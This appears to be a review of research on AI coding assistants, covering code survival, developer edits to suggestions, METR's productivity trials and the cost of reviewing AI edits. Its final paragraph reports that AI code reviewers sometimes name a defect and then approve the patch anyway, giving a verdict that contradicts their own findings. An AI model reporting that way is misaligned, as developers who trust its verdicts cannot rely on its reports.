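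In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the same researchers repeated the analysis in 88 ways. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, almost never appeared to be modified sooner than human code. Code from Devin, which works more independently, appeared to be modified sooner in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects when each line counted as independent evidence, but in only three after allowing for similarities within a project.

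These results give little support to the fear that agents' code is disposable. Survival doesn't prove quality, though, because people change good code to add features, and bad code can last for months when nobody looks at it. The measure also suits refactoring poorly because it tracks only added lines, so an edit that replaces 30 lines with two counts as two lines.

### What developers change after accepting

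*How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) covers the first minutes and hours after developers accept a suggestion. The data come from a VS Code extension that offered code from 20 models and saved the file whenever the developer paused for a second. The researchers kept versions at least ten seconds apart and used a diff program to follow the accepted code from one version to the next. The resulting dataset contains 53,614 edits to 5,831 suggestions, made by 1,141 developers. About three-quarters of the edits were in Python, the rest in JavaScript and TypeScript.

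Most of these suggestions were autocomplete, and only 697 (12%) started from a comment in ordinary language, so the study is indirect evidence about prompted edits. The models are also old, and the newest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is from February 2025.

| Type of edit | Share of edits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changing what the code does | 56% | Adding a condition to a loop |
| Improving its quality | 14% | Adding a missing bracket |
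| Customizing it | 10% | Renaming `output` to `output_list` |
| Removing it | 9% | Deleting the suggestion |

A language model assigned these labels and agreed with human raters on 94% of a sample. Nobody asked the developers for their reasons, so the table is better evidence of what they changed than of why they changed it.

Removal looks rare in the table because a developer can change a suggestion many times but usually removes it only once. Developers abandoned 31% of suggestions within 15 minutes, and an acceptance rate would count all of these as successes. In 21% of cases, the first edit was a removal. When developers customized the code first, their next edit was a removal 23% of the time.

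The developers seldom made extensive repairs. Most kept nearly all of a suggestion or none of it, and in 36% of cases the developer's own additions made up less than 5% of the final code. Removals tended to come first, after an average of 24 minutes, followed by quality fixes after 28 minutes and customization after 49. Changes to what the code does came later still, and many of those may be further development, such as adding a feature, rather than corrections.

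The study excluded versions that no longer resembled the original suggestion, which probably removed some of the heaviest rewrites. Accepted code may therefore look more stable in the results than it was.

### Can a model infer what the developer wants?

A developer's first correction can help show what was wrong, so an assistant could use it to propose the rest. Liang and colleagues gave models the code a developer had accepted, the surrounding code and the developer's first edit, and asked for the final version. The real edits had no tests, so the researchers could measure only how closely the models' text matched the developers'. To judge correctness, they wrote 15 small Python problems and graded the answers on a scale where 1 is perfect.

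Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.71 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.69, but with only 15 problems that difference is not meaningful. Qwen3-8B, the best of the small models the researchers fine-tuned on real edits, scored 0.53.

When the large models failed, they usually undid what the developer had just done, which accounted for 71% of their errors. In one problem, the developer had typed a `#` to begin a comment. With shorter variable names, the code was:

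```python
for i, a in enumerate(values):
    for j, b in enumerate(values):
        #
        if i != j:
            gap = abs(a - b)
```

DeepSeek deleted the `#` and rewrote the inner loop:

```python
for i, a in enumerate(values):
    for j in range(i + 1, len(values)):
        gap = abs(a - values[j])
```

The new loop finds the same close pairs with fewer comparisons, but the developer only wanted to explain the line below. The large models changed an average of 3.5 lines that should have stayed the same, compared with 1.5 for the fine-tuned models. But the fine-tuned models sometimes stopped at the developer's first edit when more changes were needed.

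Fine-tuning also brought the small models' answers closer to the real edits. It helped least with changes to what the code does, which are the most common type of edit.

### METR's trials

Survival says nothing about time. A developer might keep every line of an edit that took longer to request and check than to type. To measure time, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomized trial for METR. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The trial worked like this:

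1. The developers listed real tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
2. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task.
3. They did the work, submitted it for review and made any changes the reviewer wanted.
4. They reported the total time, including the time spent on changes after the review.

Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer on average when they were allowed to use AI than when they were not, after the researchers adjusted for each task's forecast difficulty. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

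*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyses the trial and reproduces its 19% figure, but the interval just includes zero under a more cautious method suited to so few developers. The same data also support an estimate of 24% more hours in total. They are also consistent with AI having saved time on most tasks but lost more than that on the rest.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest because the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects (METR, 2026).

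| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new results unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most, and METR thinks the true savings were probably larger.

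Other problems could make the estimate too high or too low. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their time hard to record. Some also said the quality of their work differed with and without AI. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged more developers from taking part. It is now considering other designs, including shorter trials with higher pay.

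### Other trials on existing code

METR's trials combine bug fixes with new features, and there don't seem to be any large trials that report separate times for fixing, refactoring and documenting code. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) does separate the first change to a program from later maintenance. It had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to an existing Java web application, and the median time was 30.7% lower for those who used AI. The researchers treat this result as observational, so differences between the groups may explain part of it.

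In the second phase, new participants extended code from the first phase without using AI. Each was randomly assigned code that had been written with or without an assistant. There was no significant difference in completion time or code quality between the two groups. Saving time in the first phase therefore didn't seem to create extra work for the next developer, at least for one feature in one application. The experiment took place in late 2024, before agents were common.

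In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar web application, first without Copilot and then with it. The students worked faster and passed more tests with Copilot, but did no better on questions about how the code worked (p = 0.59). Everyone used Copilot second, after half an hour in the same codebase, so practice may explain some of the gain in speed. That practice also makes the lack of improvement in understanding more surprising.

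In their paper *ChatGPT* (2026), Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues asked ten advanced students to repair an unfinished registration feature in a program of 35,000 lines. Three of the five students with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. With such small groups, the difference could easily be due to chance.

An industry comparison on robotics code found the opposite. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), developers with an agent finished 3 of 12 attempts in time on the first day, compared with 9 of 12 without one. They found the debugging task easier with the agent and the documentation task harder. Nobody finished the documentation in time, but the versions written with the agent at least partly met the requirements, and the others didn't. Each task had only two attempts with the agent and two without, so these results are largely anecdotal.

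### Why do the results differ?

Familiarity with the code is a likely reason. In METR's first trial, AI slowed developers more on the tasks they knew best. AI seemed to help in the two student experiments, which both used unfamiliar code. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reports a company survey of 74 respondents in which 30% said an agent's main value was in unfamiliar code or technology and 31% said it was speed on their usual tasks. But the students also had less experience and different tasks, so familiarity may not be the whole explanation.

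The effect of general experience is less consistent. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) summarizes three company field experiments with 4,867 developers, who completed 26% more tasks with AI. Less experienced developers gained the most. Borg and colleagues describe a Google trial with 96 developers in which AI users were 21% faster and senior developers gained more than junior ones. The 21% difference was not statistically significant after the researchers allowed for skill and familiarity with the task.

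Task size explains little of the difference in results so far. METR's tasks took about two hours on average, but the robotics tasks had limits of 30 to 60 minutes and still went worse with an agent. The students' features took about as little time as the robotics tasks and went better. None of these trials gave the same developers small and large versions of a task, which would test the effect of size directly.

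Newer tools probably do save time. METR's estimate for its returning developers moved from a slowdown to a saving, and the intervals for the two trials overlap only slightly. But only 10 of the original 16 developers returned, and by then they had more practice with AI. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is a larger but observational study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Commits rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% after developers added agents that work alongside them, and by 180% with agents that work unattended.

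Results also depend on how productivity is measured. Developers can make more commits by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, and completing more tasks doesn't necessarily mean spending less time on each. In their review of the research, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures of productivity, while a typical study used five. The field experiments' estimates are also very uncertain. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that weekly pull requests rose by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture, and that many developers didn't use the tool they had been given.

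### What it costs to check an edit

An edit saves time only if requesting and checking it takes less time than it replaces. Let *w* be the time to make the change by hand, *p* the time to write the request and wait, *r* the time to read the result, *c* the time to correct an accepted edit, and *a* the chance of accepting it. If the developer makes the change by hand after rejecting an edit, the expected time with AI is:

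*p* + *r* + *a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × *w*

A request saves time on average when *p* + *r* < *a* × (*w* − *c*), where *p* + *r* is the time spent writing the request, waiting and reading the answer, *a* is the acceptance rate, *w* is the time the change takes by hand, and *c* is the time spent correcting an accepted edit. Suppose the change takes ten minutes by hand and an accepted edit needs two minutes of correction. With an acceptance rate of 44%, the developer saves time only if writing the request, waiting and reading the answer take less than about three and a half minutes. At 85%, the limit is almost seven minutes. A request may not save any time on a one-minute change.

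In METR's first trial, developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. Together, these would take about 15 minutes of a task that took 119 minutes instead of 100, although the developers also spent less time writing code and searching for information.

According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), a reviewer needs to consider how a change fits the design, what depends on it and what else it could affect, as well as whether the changed lines look right. Ordinary review tools don't show which code calls a changed function, so a broken caller like `send_invoice` is easy to miss.

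Over-editing makes review harder, because a reviewer can overlook an important line among the irrelevant ones. No recent experiments seem to measure how many more errors reviewers miss as an AI-written diff grows, but AI does seem to give them more to read. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work. Anderson and colleagues found that students with ChatGPT changed an average of 14.9 lines each time they saved a file, compared with 5.7 without it.

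Review can also delay releases. Demirer and colleagues found that the 180% increase in commits came with only a 30% increase in releases. They attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing pull requests, though their data can't isolate the effect of review.

Some of the extra work falls on colleagues. The company survey asked developers how much time their own tools saved, not how much time they spent on other people's AI-generated work. Of the technical staff who used agents, 51% said agents had lowered their mental load and 31% said agents had raised it. METR's first trial did include the time developers spent on corrections after review. According to *Counting the Bandages*, developers spent 5.2 minutes more per task on these corrections with AI, but the interval runs from 0.6 minutes less to 12.1 minutes more.

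Careful checking seems to go with better understanding. In the experiment by Qiao and colleagues, students who understood the code better went back after writing to inspect it 4.7 times as often as the others. The study can't show whether inspecting the code improved their understanding or whether students who understood more were more inclined to inspect it.

Another model can do some of the checking, but current AI reviewers comment too much on style and too little on correctness and security, according to *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026). They can also find a mistake and approve the patch anyway. In a test of plausible but wrong patches in *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), Claude Haiku accepted 28 patches at high effort and named the defect in 16 of those reviews, so a developer who read only the verdicts would miss those warnings.
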